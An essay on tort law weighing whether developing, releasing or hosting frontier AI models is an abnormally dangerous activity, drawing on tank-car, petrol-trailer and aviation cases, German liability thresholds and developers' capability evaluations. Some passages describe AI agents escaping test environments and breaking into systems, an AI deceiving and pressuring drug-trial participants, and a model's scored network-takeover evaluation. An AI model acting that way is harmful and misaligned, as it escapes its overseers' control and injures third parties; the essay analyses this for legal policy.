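| (b) Likelihood that the harm will be great | Quantities, toxicity, the number of people nearby | How bad a plausible accident would be |
| (c) Inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care | Accidents that happened to careful operators | What reasonable care is, and how much danger it leaves |
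| (d) Extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage | The number of people who do it | Whether to count those who carry it on or those who benefit, and how many is enough |
| (e) Inappropriateness to the place | Distances and population | Whether the activity belongs there |
| (f) Extent to which danger outweighs value to the community | Sales and jobs | Nearly all of it |

The first three factors together describe residual risk. Section 520 does not assign weights to the factors. According to its comments, a court need not find all six, and a slight chance of an accident can suffice if the harm would be great enough. Two judges can therefore agree on every fact and still classify the activity differently.

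The third Restatement (2010) went back to two conditions. Under section 20, which Shavell quotes, the activity must carry a large and foreseeable danger of physical harm that remains "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be one of common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a factor, and its location matters only if it affects the size of the risk or whether the activity is common.

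The standard of care in the test has also changed since 1938, from "the utmost care" to reasonable care by "all actors." Reasonable care leaves more danger than the utmost care does, so more activities should meet the new condition. But "all actors" includes people other than the one carrying on the activity, so a danger that exists only because someone else may be careless no longer counts. Many state courts still use the six factors, and the leading cases were decided under them.

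### A tank car that leaked

On 2 January 1979 the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. The chemical, used to make acrylic fibres and plastics, is flammable, highly toxic and possibly carcinogenic. The car leaked about 4,000 gallons at a switching yard in the Chicago suburbs, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. Illinois ordered the yard's owner, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, to clean up the spill, which cost just under $1 million. The railroad sued Cyanamid.

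The trial judge imposed strict liability, relying most heavily on factor (e), because the yard adjoined a residential area. Judge Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, reversed that decision for the Seventh Circuit in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) explains Posner's reasoning at length.

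Posner suggested starting with factor (c). Negligence is the normal rule, and it works well when care prevents accidents. Strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent but that the defendant could avoid by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. His model case was *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden. The balloon did about $15 of damage, and the crowd of more than two hundred who ran in after it brought the total to $90. No amount of care would have prevented the damage, because the balloonist could not steer, but he could have avoided it by flying somewhere less populated or not flying at all.

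Posner, by contrast, blamed the tank car spill on carelessness, not on any property of acrylonitrile that made careful handling ineffective, as might happen with a chemical that eats through steel. With a carefully maintained car, the danger of a spill was "negligible". He also was not persuaded that railroads should send such cargo around cities, because the network's hubs are in cities and a longer journey on worse track could make an accident more likely.

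He also insisted that abnormal danger is a property of activities and not of substances. Acrylonitrile is toxic wherever it is, but the court had to classify the act of moving it by rail through a populated area. Cyanamid had shipped the chemical and had not carried it, and in Posner's view a manufacturer does not engage in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands. (The same argument is open to an AI developer whose model other companies run.)

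The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a court describes the activity. "Shipping chemicals by rail" is common and has a good safety record, while "shipping 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile past three thousand people" is rare and sounds alarming. The trial judge chose something close to the second description and found the activity uncommon because very few companies do it, although shipments went out almost daily.

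Later proceedings in the case count against Posner's view that negligence law was perfectly adequate. The railroad went back to the trial court and asked for judgment on its negligence claim. Cyanamid produced some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car, and the court refused to decide the point without a trial. Sykes points out that when several parties have handled something, a victim may be unable to recover because it is hard to know which of them was at fault. Even when care would have prevented an accident, the victim can't always prove a lack of care. The rental business in the PocketOS example could face the same difficulty, because three companies were involved.

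Sykes also argues, on more theoretical grounds, that a large residual risk makes the choice of rule more important, because someone must bear the loss, but doesn't show that injurers should bear it. People near a rail yard can also move away, and full compensation gives them less reason to. Posner partly acknowledged this when he compared living beside the yard to building a house between the runways at O'Hare airport. Sykes also thinks factor (e) should never have been on the list, because a court that can decide a place is inappropriate for an activity can also decide that carrying on the activity there is negligent.

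Even so, Sykes considers the outcome sensible, partly because the railroad had agreed to handle such cargo and had arguably accepted the risk. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) is much more critical. Most torts casebooks include the opinion, and the essay blames its influence for courts' reluctance to classify any activity as abnormally dangerous. The case was perhaps a poor basis for a general rule, since the victim was a railroad rather than one of the families who had to leave.

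### A petrol trailer that came loose

The Washington Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972). On 22 November 1967, Carol House, aged 17, was driving home from work in Olympia. On a ramp above her road, a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of petrol broke away from its truck, went through a fence and landed upside down. She drove into the spilled petrol in the dark, and it exploded and killed her.

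Nobody established why the trailer came loose. The trucking company showed that it had regularly serviced the vehicle, that 95% of such rigs used the same type of coupling, and that even a very careful inspection would not have revealed the weakness in the metal. The jury found no negligence. The Supreme Court held the defendants strictly liable and sent the case back for a trial only on damages.

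In Siegler v. Kuhlman, the court imposed strict liability for hauling petrol partly because a petrol fire usually destroys the evidence of what caused it. The Restatement's six factors don't include this loss of evidence, though it directly affects whether a victim can prove negligence. Posner later used it to distinguish Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid from Siegler, because the leaking tank car in Indiana Harbor had not exploded and could still be examined.

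The other main reason was residual risk. Hidden defects in the metal, defects in the road and the carelessness of other drivers could all cause a disaster however careful the haulier was. Other drivers' carelessness would not count under the third Restatement's wording. Justice Rosellini, who agreed with the result, also would not have held the company liable if a careless driver had hit the truck.

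The court, like Posner, classified the activity rather than the substance. Every car on that road had petrol in its tank, so the deciding factor was carrying thousands of gallons of it as freight at motorway speeds. The judges contrasted this with a case from the year before, in which they had declined to impose strict liability for a burst water main.

The court paid almost no attention to common usage, and even conceded that hauling petrol is in many respects "no more unusual" than collecting water. According to the list Shavell takes from the third Restatement, other courts have found the transport of hazardous substances to be common, and one of them might well have denied Carol House's family any compensation.

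### Aircraft and cars

An activity's classification can also change over time, as it did for aviation. A model law of 1922, which 23 states adopted, made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. A comment in the 1938 Restatement described even the best aeroplane as "so incapable of complete control" that flying created a risk to people below, however careful everyone was. But the commissioners responsible for the model law withdrew it as obsolete in 1943, and by 1987 only six states still imposed strict liability, and only on the aircraft's owner.

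Those counts come from the Washington Supreme Court's *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* (1987). In December 1984, an aircraft ran out of fuel and came down on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage in Seattle, causing $3,199.89 in damage. Its engine had been newly converted, and the fuel system was still awaiting certification. The court, which had also decided *Siegler*, held by five votes to four that Crosby would have to prove negligence.

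The majority went through the six factors quickly. It reasoned that flying was statistically safer than driving, that federal regulation and better technology meant due care could sufficiently reduce the danger to people on the ground, and that aviation was now "an integral part of modern society". A separate section of the second Restatement, 520A, kept strict liability for ground damage from aircraft, but the majority found no case relying on it and declined to follow it.

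Justice Brachtenbach objected in dissent that the majority's safety statistics included scheduled airlines, although the aircraft that hit Crosby's garage was private. Private and other general aviation had an accident rate more than six and a half times as high, and that rate had barely changed, from 9.86 per 100,000 flying hours in 1980 to 9.56 in 1984. He also disputed that flying was in common usage, because many people travel by air but very few fly the plane. He gave the proportion of pilots as both ".0003 percent" and 3 in 10,000, which are different numbers. He compared flying to elevators, which nearly everyone rides but hardly anyone operates. Ten years earlier, the court had found crop dusting uncommon when 287 aircraft did it, even though it was prevalent in the Yakima Valley.

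The dissent seems right about the statistics, because the safety record of airliners is weak evidence of how safe a converted aircraft with an uncertified fuel system is. Crosby had asked the court to treat test flights as a separate activity. The majority replied that the question was whether care could control the danger, not whether test flights were more dangerous than other flights, and it thought government oversight of testing was enough. By that reasoning, heavy regulation of an activity counts against strict liability because it is evidence that care can control the danger.

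Driving was never classed as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), the Georgia Court of Appeals rejected an argument that the law should class automobiles with ferocious animals, because it thought the danger lay in how people drove. There were then only about 140,000 motor vehicles in the whole United States, so cars did not escape strict liability by being common.

Aircraft moved from strict liability to negligence both because care had become more effective and because flying had become ordinary. But an activity can spread quickly without becoming safer, and under section 20 its spread alone could be enough to take it out of strict liability.

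### Whether it should matter how many people do it

Under the third Restatement, an activity is in common usage if a large fraction of the people in the community carry it on, as with driving. An activity carried on by only one company can also qualify if it is "pervasive", as when a single utility's gas pipes run under every street. Courts have found dams, crop irrigation, pesticide spraying and firework displays to be in common usage, though other courts have decided the opposite for pesticides. The count depends on whom the court includes, even though common usage seems the easiest of the factors to count.

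In a 2018 article, Shavell argues that it is a mistake to require that the activity be uncommon. He imagines one person in a community who does something dangerous to the neighbours, where strict liability would usefully reduce the risk. If many people take up the same activity, the reason for strict liability applies to each of them, yet the law now exempts them all. Suppose that an activity causes $70 of expected harm each time, even with proper care. One person who does it a hundred times a year causes $7,000 of expected harm and is strictly liable. Ten thousand people who each do the same cause $70 million of expected harm and are liable only for negligence.

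Shavell also finds that the 1938 Restatement's advisers devised this requirement themselves, although the Restatement was supposed to summarise existing law. He conjectures that they wanted a convenient way to keep strict liability within narrow limits.

Posner's opinion contains the most direct answer. He reasoned that if an activity is extremely common, people probably do not see it as very hazardous, or there are known ways of making it safe. That may often be true, but an activity that care makes safe already fails the first condition, so the second is redundant in that case. Posner also suggested that uncommon activities are not presumed to be valuable. Sykes replies that reservoirs and blasting can be enormously valuable, and that few companies make airliners, which are valuable too.

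A different defence relies on George Fletcher's idea of reciprocal risk, which also appears in arguments about dogs and bears. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so none of them has a special claim to compensation from the rest. This argument works well for collisions between cars. Sykes adds that if each driver had to pay for the other's damage, a careful driver could end up compensating the careless one who caused the crash. Shavell also accepts the exception for collisions. The argument works less well for pedestrians and cyclists, who put drivers in very little danger.

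Courts have also worried about the disruption that strict liability would cause. In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), a driver whose epilepsy had been under control for years had a seizure and crashed through the wall of a bicycle shop, injuring one of its owners. The California Court of Appeal refused to hold him strictly liable. It relied on an earlier warning that the settlement of accident claims would become chaotic until courts had worked out the details case by case, and that only a legislature could prevent this, by enacting a complete scheme. That is a good reason for judges not to impose strict liability on drivers themselves, but it doesn't show that negligence is the better rule.

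Shavell's strongest evidence that the requirement is unnecessary is that he finds no other country that uses it. England is a less clear case than he suggests. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords declined to apply *Rylands* to a leaking water pipe that served a block of flats. Lord Bingham said that the rule covers only a use of land that is "extraordinary and unusual", which seems to exclude a use that everyone makes of their land.

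Shavell's argument is the stronger one on accident prevention. The requirement that an activity be uncommon is easier to defend as a limit on what courts should do by themselves, because changing the rule for a common activity affects millions of people and their insurance. German law fits that view. Its courts have almost no general power to create strict liability, but its legislature has imposed it for driving, the most common dangerous activity.

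### Lines drawn with a number

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle is liable for the harm it does on the road without proof of fault. The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has control of it. Section 8 exempts vehicles that by design cannot exceed 20 km/h, and for these the victim has to prove negligence. This threshold is very easy to observe because the manufacturer knows the vehicle's top speed before any accident happens.

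The number presumably stands in for how much damage a vehicle can do. It does so imperfectly, because the energy of a moving vehicle depends on its mass (m) as well as its speed (v):

E = ½mv²

A 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 145 kilojoules of kinetic energy. A ten-tonne tractor at 20 km/h has slightly more, about 154 kilojoules, but is exempt. An electric scooter and its rider, weighing 100 kg together, have about 1.5 kilojoules at 20 km/h.

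The German government nevertheless wants to remove scooters from the exemption. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026) contains its bill on liability for accidents involving small electric vehicles. Germany has allowed these vehicles on its roads since 2019, and the law defines them as having a maximum speed of 20 km/h, so all of them fell within the exemption. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of insured scooters rose from 180,000 to 990,000, and the claims that insurers settled for damage to other people rose from 1,150 to 5,000.

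Those figures work out at 6.4 claims per thousand scooters in 2020 and 5.1 in 2023, so individual scooters did not become more dangerous. The bill treats the change in the number of scooters as a reason for strict liability, whereas an American court could treat it as a reason against. The economic argument in the explanatory notes is the same as Shavell's. If rental companies have to pay for accidents, they will add scooters only where the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost, including the cost of accidents.

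Whether victims can prove carelessness also matters. A scooter's insurance plate identifies the keeper but not the rider, who may have left it lying across a pavement hours earlier, so victims often cannot show who was careless. The railroad in Chicago had a similar problem.

The bill keeps the limit of 20 km/h and names small electric vehicles as an exception to it. The Act already contains one such exception, for vehicles driving autonomously, which are under strict liability at any speed. A lower limit would also have brought in slow farm and construction machinery. According to the notes, this was unnecessary, since 2,493 farm tractors were involved in accidents in 2016 and 2,317 in 2024. Motorised wheelchairs stay exempt, partly because they let disabled people take part in ordinary life.

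In July 2026 the opposition party AfD proposed an amendment, published by the Bundestag (2026), that would cover only scooters rented out commercially. Some evidence supports this distinction. Rented scooters were about a fifth of all scooters in 2023 but caused roughly 40% of the damage to third parties, so each was around two and a half times as harmful as a privately owned one. If the amendment passed, a legislature that began with a single number would be sorting by speed, type of vehicle and business model.

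Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990 uses many numerical thresholds instead of one. It makes the operator of an industrial installation strictly liable for injury and property damage that the installation causes through soil, air or water, but only if the installation belongs to a type listed in an annex. Many entries apply only above a stated capacity, such as the heat output of a furnace or the quantity of a chemical in storage. Capacity is a proxy for how much could escape. Like top speed, it is a property of the equipment that an operator can check before building anything, and it does not depend on how well the operator runs the installation. An operator whose installation is just below the threshold is not strictly liable under the Act, even if the installation is old and surrounded by houses.

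The United States instead based its numbers for nuclear accidents on measurements of what had happened. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared second layer of cover. Under provisions that Congress considered in 1966, operators also give up their usual defences if there is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims then have to prove only that they suffered damage and that the incident caused it. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) describes the Act and proposes a similar insurance scheme for AI.

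The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether an accident qualifies, and no court can review its decision. Under its regulations, an accident must meet two tests, one for radiation outside the site and one for damage. It meets the radiation test if, for example, somebody outside the site faces a whole-body dose above 20 rem. (Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) It meets the damage test if, for example, five people outside the site die or go to hospital with radiation injuries within 30 days, or if total damage there reaches $5 million.

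These numbers are meant to identify a disaster so large that arguing over fault would be pointless or cruel. Because the harm is measured only after an accident, neither the operator nor its neighbours can know in advance which rule will apply. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and tens of thousands of people left their homes. It was the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but the highest estimated dose to anyone outside the site was below 0.1 rem, and in 1980 the Commission decided that it had not been an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Residents who sued over their illnesses therefore still had to prove that the plant's operators had breached their duty.

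## Whether developing a frontier model passes the courts' test

A court following the third Restatement would ask the same two questions about AI as about petrol: whether a serious danger of physical harm remains after reasonable care, and whether the activity is in common usage. As in the tank car case, the answers depend on how the court describes the activity, and advocates of strict liability for AI describe it in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, covers the "development and release" of frontier models. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* refers to training and deploying advanced systems. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, instead suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could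 collect the full amount from either. Under that description, a company that only trained the model would owe nothing.

### Five activities to choose from

| Activity | Who carries it on | How an outsider could get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A handful of companies | Thieves take the finished weights and run the model |
| Internal testing and use | The same companies, and outside evaluators | An agent leaves its test environment and damages someone else's systems |
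| Release | The same companies, and smaller developers | A customer misuses the model, or it malfunctions in a customer's hands |
| Hosting | Developers, cloud companies, and anyone who downloads published weights | Much the same, but the host can watch what happens and stop it |
| Use | Businesses and members of the public | A user's agent goes wrong, or the user plans an attack |

Training by itself is the weakest candidate. A file of weights injures nobody until someone runs it. Ramakrishnan stresses that developers create a risk when they fail to protect weights from insiders and hostile states, but that risk depends on a thief. (Training also involves letting a model practise tasks. If it practised on a live network, a court would probably treat that as testing.)

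Internal testing and use come closest to the old cases. According to Ramakrishnan, developers run their most powerful models inside the company, mainly to speed up AI research and partly to test and monitor other models. If one of these models escapes and damages a stranger's systems, no customer has misused it and no other company has modified it. This closely fits Blackburn's description, in *Rylands v Fletcher*, of a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes. Most of the proposals nevertheless focus on release, where the legal difficulties are greater.

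### Danger that remains after reasonable care

Weil, Porcaro and Renee Henson all rely on the premise that serious danger remains even when developers take care. Henson's 2024 article defends strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every best practice and still release something that helps a user shut down a city's power grid. He quotes a letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic described best practices in AI safety as a matter of original research. Porcaro reasons that guardrails will always be imperfect in a complex system that accepts any text and doesn't respond the same way every time. Practising lawyers have begun to take up the point. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care in using AI agents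 can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

The danger must also be foreseeable, and the developers' own statements would make it harder for them to argue that it wasn't. Weil points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ramakrishnan cites commitments that AI companies made to the White House that year, including a promise to test whether their systems make weapons easier to develop.

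It is harder to show that care does not remove the danger. Porcaro calls OpenAI's break-ins of July 2026 "a perfect example", but by his own account the company tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. An accident that follows poor precautions is evidence of carelessness, as Posner concluded about the leaking tank car. The petrol trailer would be a better precedent, because even a careful inspection would have missed its defect. In a comparable AI case, the developer would have properly isolated its test network and monitored the agent, but still lost control of it.

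Critics also object that a court can hardly call the risk highly significant when experts disagree about its size. Weil accepts that there is no clear agreement on its size or timing. He has replied to one such critic that frontier AI could still meet the legal test, although he expects a dispute over this condition. Blasting has an accident record, but the estimate for an AI catastrophe may depend on one probability that nobody can measure. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines a system whose deployment carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which gives an expected harm of $2 billion. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a hundred million would get $10,000, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

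A judge may not need to settle on a precise probability of harm, because the second Restatement's comments say a slight chance can be enough if the potential harm is sufficiently great. That supports Weil's argument wherever experts agree about the severity of the harm and disagree only about its probability.

The third Restatement creates a different problem for Weil, because it requires the danger to remain even when "all actors" take reasonable care. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is not taking reasonable care, so the wording, read literally, excludes deliberate misuse, which is the danger in several of Weil's examples. It still covers harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted. In one of his examples, a company has an AI system run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and some suffer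 terrible side effects. In states that still use the six factors, a plaintiff has a better chance of getting misuse counted, because those factors do not mention everyone else's care.

### Selling a dangerous thing and using it

Ramakrishnan's main doctrinal objection concerns the release of a model. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to those who sell or distribute dangerous items rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), an Oregon case about a gun manufacturer, the court required a danger "inherent in the activity itself". A comment in the third Restatement similarly attributes the danger of guns to their improper use, not their sale. Posner took much the same view of chemical manufacturers.

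Weil distinguishes AI from guns because AI developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. This is a good reason to make developers responsible for misuse, but it is in tension with his main premise, because the better the safeguards work, the less danger remains after reasonable care. He would presumably answer that the safeguards work well enough to be worth improving but can't be relied on.

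A stronger reply is available when the developer also hosts the model. A gun shop loses control of a gun when the customer leaves, but a company that runs a model on its own servers carries out every step of the computation, can record it, and can cut the customer off. That makes the company look more like the petrol haulier than the refinery. Publishing the model's weights is much closer to a sale. By this reasoning, courts would impose strict liability on a developer that keeps control of its model and apply negligence to one that gives its model away and can no longer control its use. A statute that names release as the activity, as the Future of Life Institute's does, would avoid that result.

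Ramakrishnan also considers models that someone else has changed. Suppose a developer gives a university a copy of its weights, the university carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He finds it hard to believe that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless. He compares this with the law on component parts, where courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound part strictly liable when another company builds it into a defective product.

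He seems right about the university. But the example shows only that strict liability for *every* harm from a released model would go too far, and Weil and Henson want it for a narrower class of dangers. Ramakrishnan replies that a narrower rule would still leave most injuries to negligence law, and that courts would struggle to separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones.

### Counting those who do it

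Weil thinks common usage is the easy part of the test, because training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon, at least while it requires so much computing power. Ramakrishnan expects the condition to become an obstacle, because more developers, including some outside the United States, will soon be able to build models with highly dangerous capabilities.

Weil has the better argument about training, because even if ten times as many companies trained frontier models, they would still be a tiny fraction of any community. Ramakrishnan's prediction matters more for hosting and use. Once a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, any firm with suitable hardware can run it, and running an AI agent may become as ordinary as running a website. This objection therefore applies most strongly to Porcaro's version of strict liability, which depends on hosts and users.

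If most offices used a developer's model, the developer could also argue that its activity was pervasive, like a utility's gas pipes, even though almost nobody else trains such models. The victim would answer, much like the dissenting judge in the Seattle aircraft case, that the developer's own activity is uncommon even if customers' use of the model is common.

The answer could also differ within a single company. A model still in internal testing has no customers, so the argument from pervasiveness would fail until release. The same model might then go from uncommon to common within a year without becoming any safer. This kind of result led Shavell to call the requirement a mistake.

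### Whether releasing a model can be careless

The case for a special category is weaker if negligence already covers the decision to release a dangerous model. Weil argues that it mostly does not. If he runs someone over in his SUV, he writes, a court will consider whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, looking for a standard precaution that the developer omitted without reviewing the decision to train or deploy. Ramakrishnan replies, based on the drug cases, that marketing something unreasonably dangerous can itself be a breach of duty.

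An example with invented numbers shows where they differ. A developer finishes a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, and the developer installs every known safeguard. Releasing the model for a year is worth $500 million to the developer and its customers combined. Someone gets around the safeguards and causes a blackout that does $20 billion of harm, including deaths and injuries.

If the chance of such an attack was one in a thousand, the expected harm was $20 million and the release was reasonable. The developer was not negligent on either scholar's view, so it would owe the victims compensation only under strict liability.

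Now suppose the chance was one in twenty. The expected harm was $1 billion, twice what the release was worth. On Weil's account the victims still lose, because the developer used every known safeguard. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find that the release itself was careless. Hand's formula supports him, since withholding the model is also a precaution. Its burden is the $500 million the developer and its customers would have given up, which is less than the expected harm.

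However, the victims would have to prove those numbers. The burden equals the expected harm when the chance of harm is one in forty, so a victim whose expert says one in twenty will lose if the jury prefers an expert who says one in a hundred. Experts on AI risk disagree by far more than that. Strict liability also requires the court to judge how large the danger is, but only once, when it classifies the activity. Under the third Restatement, the court doesn't have to compare the danger with the value of the release.

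A judge might also keep the question from the jury by ruling that the developer owed no duty. Courts sometimes protect ordinary selling this way. Ramakrishnan's example is car dealers, who do not have to check whether their customers hold a driving licence. He regards such rulings as a useful way to tailor negligence, but he rejects the view that AI developers should never be liable for misuse. A judge less convinced that developers should sometimes be liable could use such a ruling to end the power grid case before anyone had estimated the risk.

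Weil's comparison with the SUV has its own weakness. A court could examine a company's decision to release a frontier model much more easily than a person's decision to drive to the shops, because the company decides after months of testing and leaves many written records, while drivers don't write risk assessments before a trip.

The developer also has options between releasing the model to everyone and not releasing it. Ramakrishnan describes staged release, in which the organisations that run critical infrastructure might get a model first so they can find and fix their weaknesses, and structured release, in which different users get different levels of access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted access to powerful models in this way. Suppose that giving grid operators a head start would have cost $50 million and cut the chance of an attack from one in twenty to one in a hundred.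 The expected harm would have fallen from $1 billion to $200 million, so omitting this step would be ordinary carelessness.

Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability* that Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are so new. But courts could already use at least one practice, restricted release, as a measure of care. Cases where a developer had no further precaution available are probably rarer than Weil's argument suggests, though they could include some of the worst ones. Even in the example, victims would bear the remaining $200 million of expected harm under negligence, because after the head start the release would be worth more than the danger.

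### Physical harm and the cases so far

Many of the harms that AI agents have caused would fail the test because they are not physical. In the July 2026 break-ins, for example, the data the agents were then known to have taken were answers to a benchmark. Porcaro acknowledges this limit but thinks courts might stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm. A blackout that stopped a hospital's ventilators would already qualify.

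No court appears to have ruled on whether developing, releasing or hosting an AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity. Porcaro wrote in July 2026 that it was only "a matter of time" before somebody made that claim. Injured people have so far relied mainly on other theories. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), one of several suits over harm to teenagers who used chatbots, a federal judge in Florida let negligence and products liability claims go forward. Ramakrishnan notes that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, so no appeals court will review that decision.

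On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order under a California statute on business practices, not compensation for an injury, so the court could decide the case without choosing between negligence and strict liability.

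Weil would prefer legislation. He writes that courts can and should treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, but he warned in 2024 that litigation might establish the rule too slowly, since developers change their behaviour when they *expect* to pay. He was still calling for changes to the law in October 2026, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026). Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour negligence for some applications or types of harm and products liability, strict liability or special legislation for others. A legislature that wanted strict liability for some models would not have to follow section 20, but it would have to define those models. It could cover release, even though courts rarely impose strict liability on sellers, and it could include stolen data.

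## Capability tests as the dividing line

A legislature that wants strict liability for some AI models could define those models by what they can do. Developers and some governments already test models for dangerous abilities before release. If a test result could set the legal line, a developer would know in advance which rule applied, much as a German tractor maker knows from its vehicle's top speed.

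### From a task to a threshold

In a capability evaluation, testers give the model a task that resembles a step towards serious harm, score the result and compare it with a threshold set in advance. They often use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide the ability.

The cyber example comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 linked steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps.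 Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say how the model would do against good defences.

The institute does not set a pass mark for this test. Anthropic has thresholds for cyber risk. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but needs people for large operations. In Tier 2, it can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods. Neither definition mentions a score, so someone has to judge which tier a result of "3 of 10" belongs in. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Mythos 5, placed it in Tier 1, although it was the strongest model at cyber tasks that the company had evaluated.

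The biological example does have a numerical threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders checked 18 critical points, and an error at any one of them would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The twelve who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the ten who used the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The newer model seems to have helped more, but its average was still more than twice the threshold.

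Other tests of the same model had the opposite result. Mythos Preview exceeded the 0.80 mark on two automated virology tasks, scoring 0.81 and 0.94. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 on the first. More than a dozen experts also rated how much the model would help someone trying to cause a biological catastrophe. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, the level Anthropic had chosen as a meaningful sign of danger. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its lower biological threshold, but it applied the matching safeguards anyway.

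That approach is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it would be awkward for deciding who pays for an injury. A statute would have to specify how to combine conflicting test results or rely on a single test. If it relied on the first virology task, a difference of 0.02 would put Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on opposite sides of the line.

### What the companies' thresholds are for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that links dangerous capabilities to precautions. The table paraphrases the main misuse thresholds from Anthropic's documents (2026 versions), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

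| Company | Cyber | Biology and chemistry | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tier 1: meaningful help with known methods. Tier 2: whole operations without people, using new methods | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2: a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Filters on dangerous requests, limits on access, protection against theft of the weights |
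| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems without people | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or does the work without people | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
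| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security for the weights, and a review of the safety case before general release |

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate help with known weapons from help with new ones, but they measure that help against different baselines. In the Mythos Preview tests, Anthropic compared the model with the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's threshold for helping novices uses those available in 2021. An older baseline makes the same model look more dangerous because it leaves out help that people could already get from other AI models. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to expected harm, which is the P × L in Hand's formula for negligence.

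None of the three companies wrote its thresholds to allocate liability. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer is expected to take precautions, and once it has taken them it may consider the release safe. In a negligence case, a court could use the framework as evidence of what reasonable care required. A strict liability statute that borrowed the threshold would change its purpose, because the developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken every precaution.

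In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public largely because of its hacking abilities. The company wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, did not require this. A liability rule tied to that policy could therefore have missed the ability that worried the company most.

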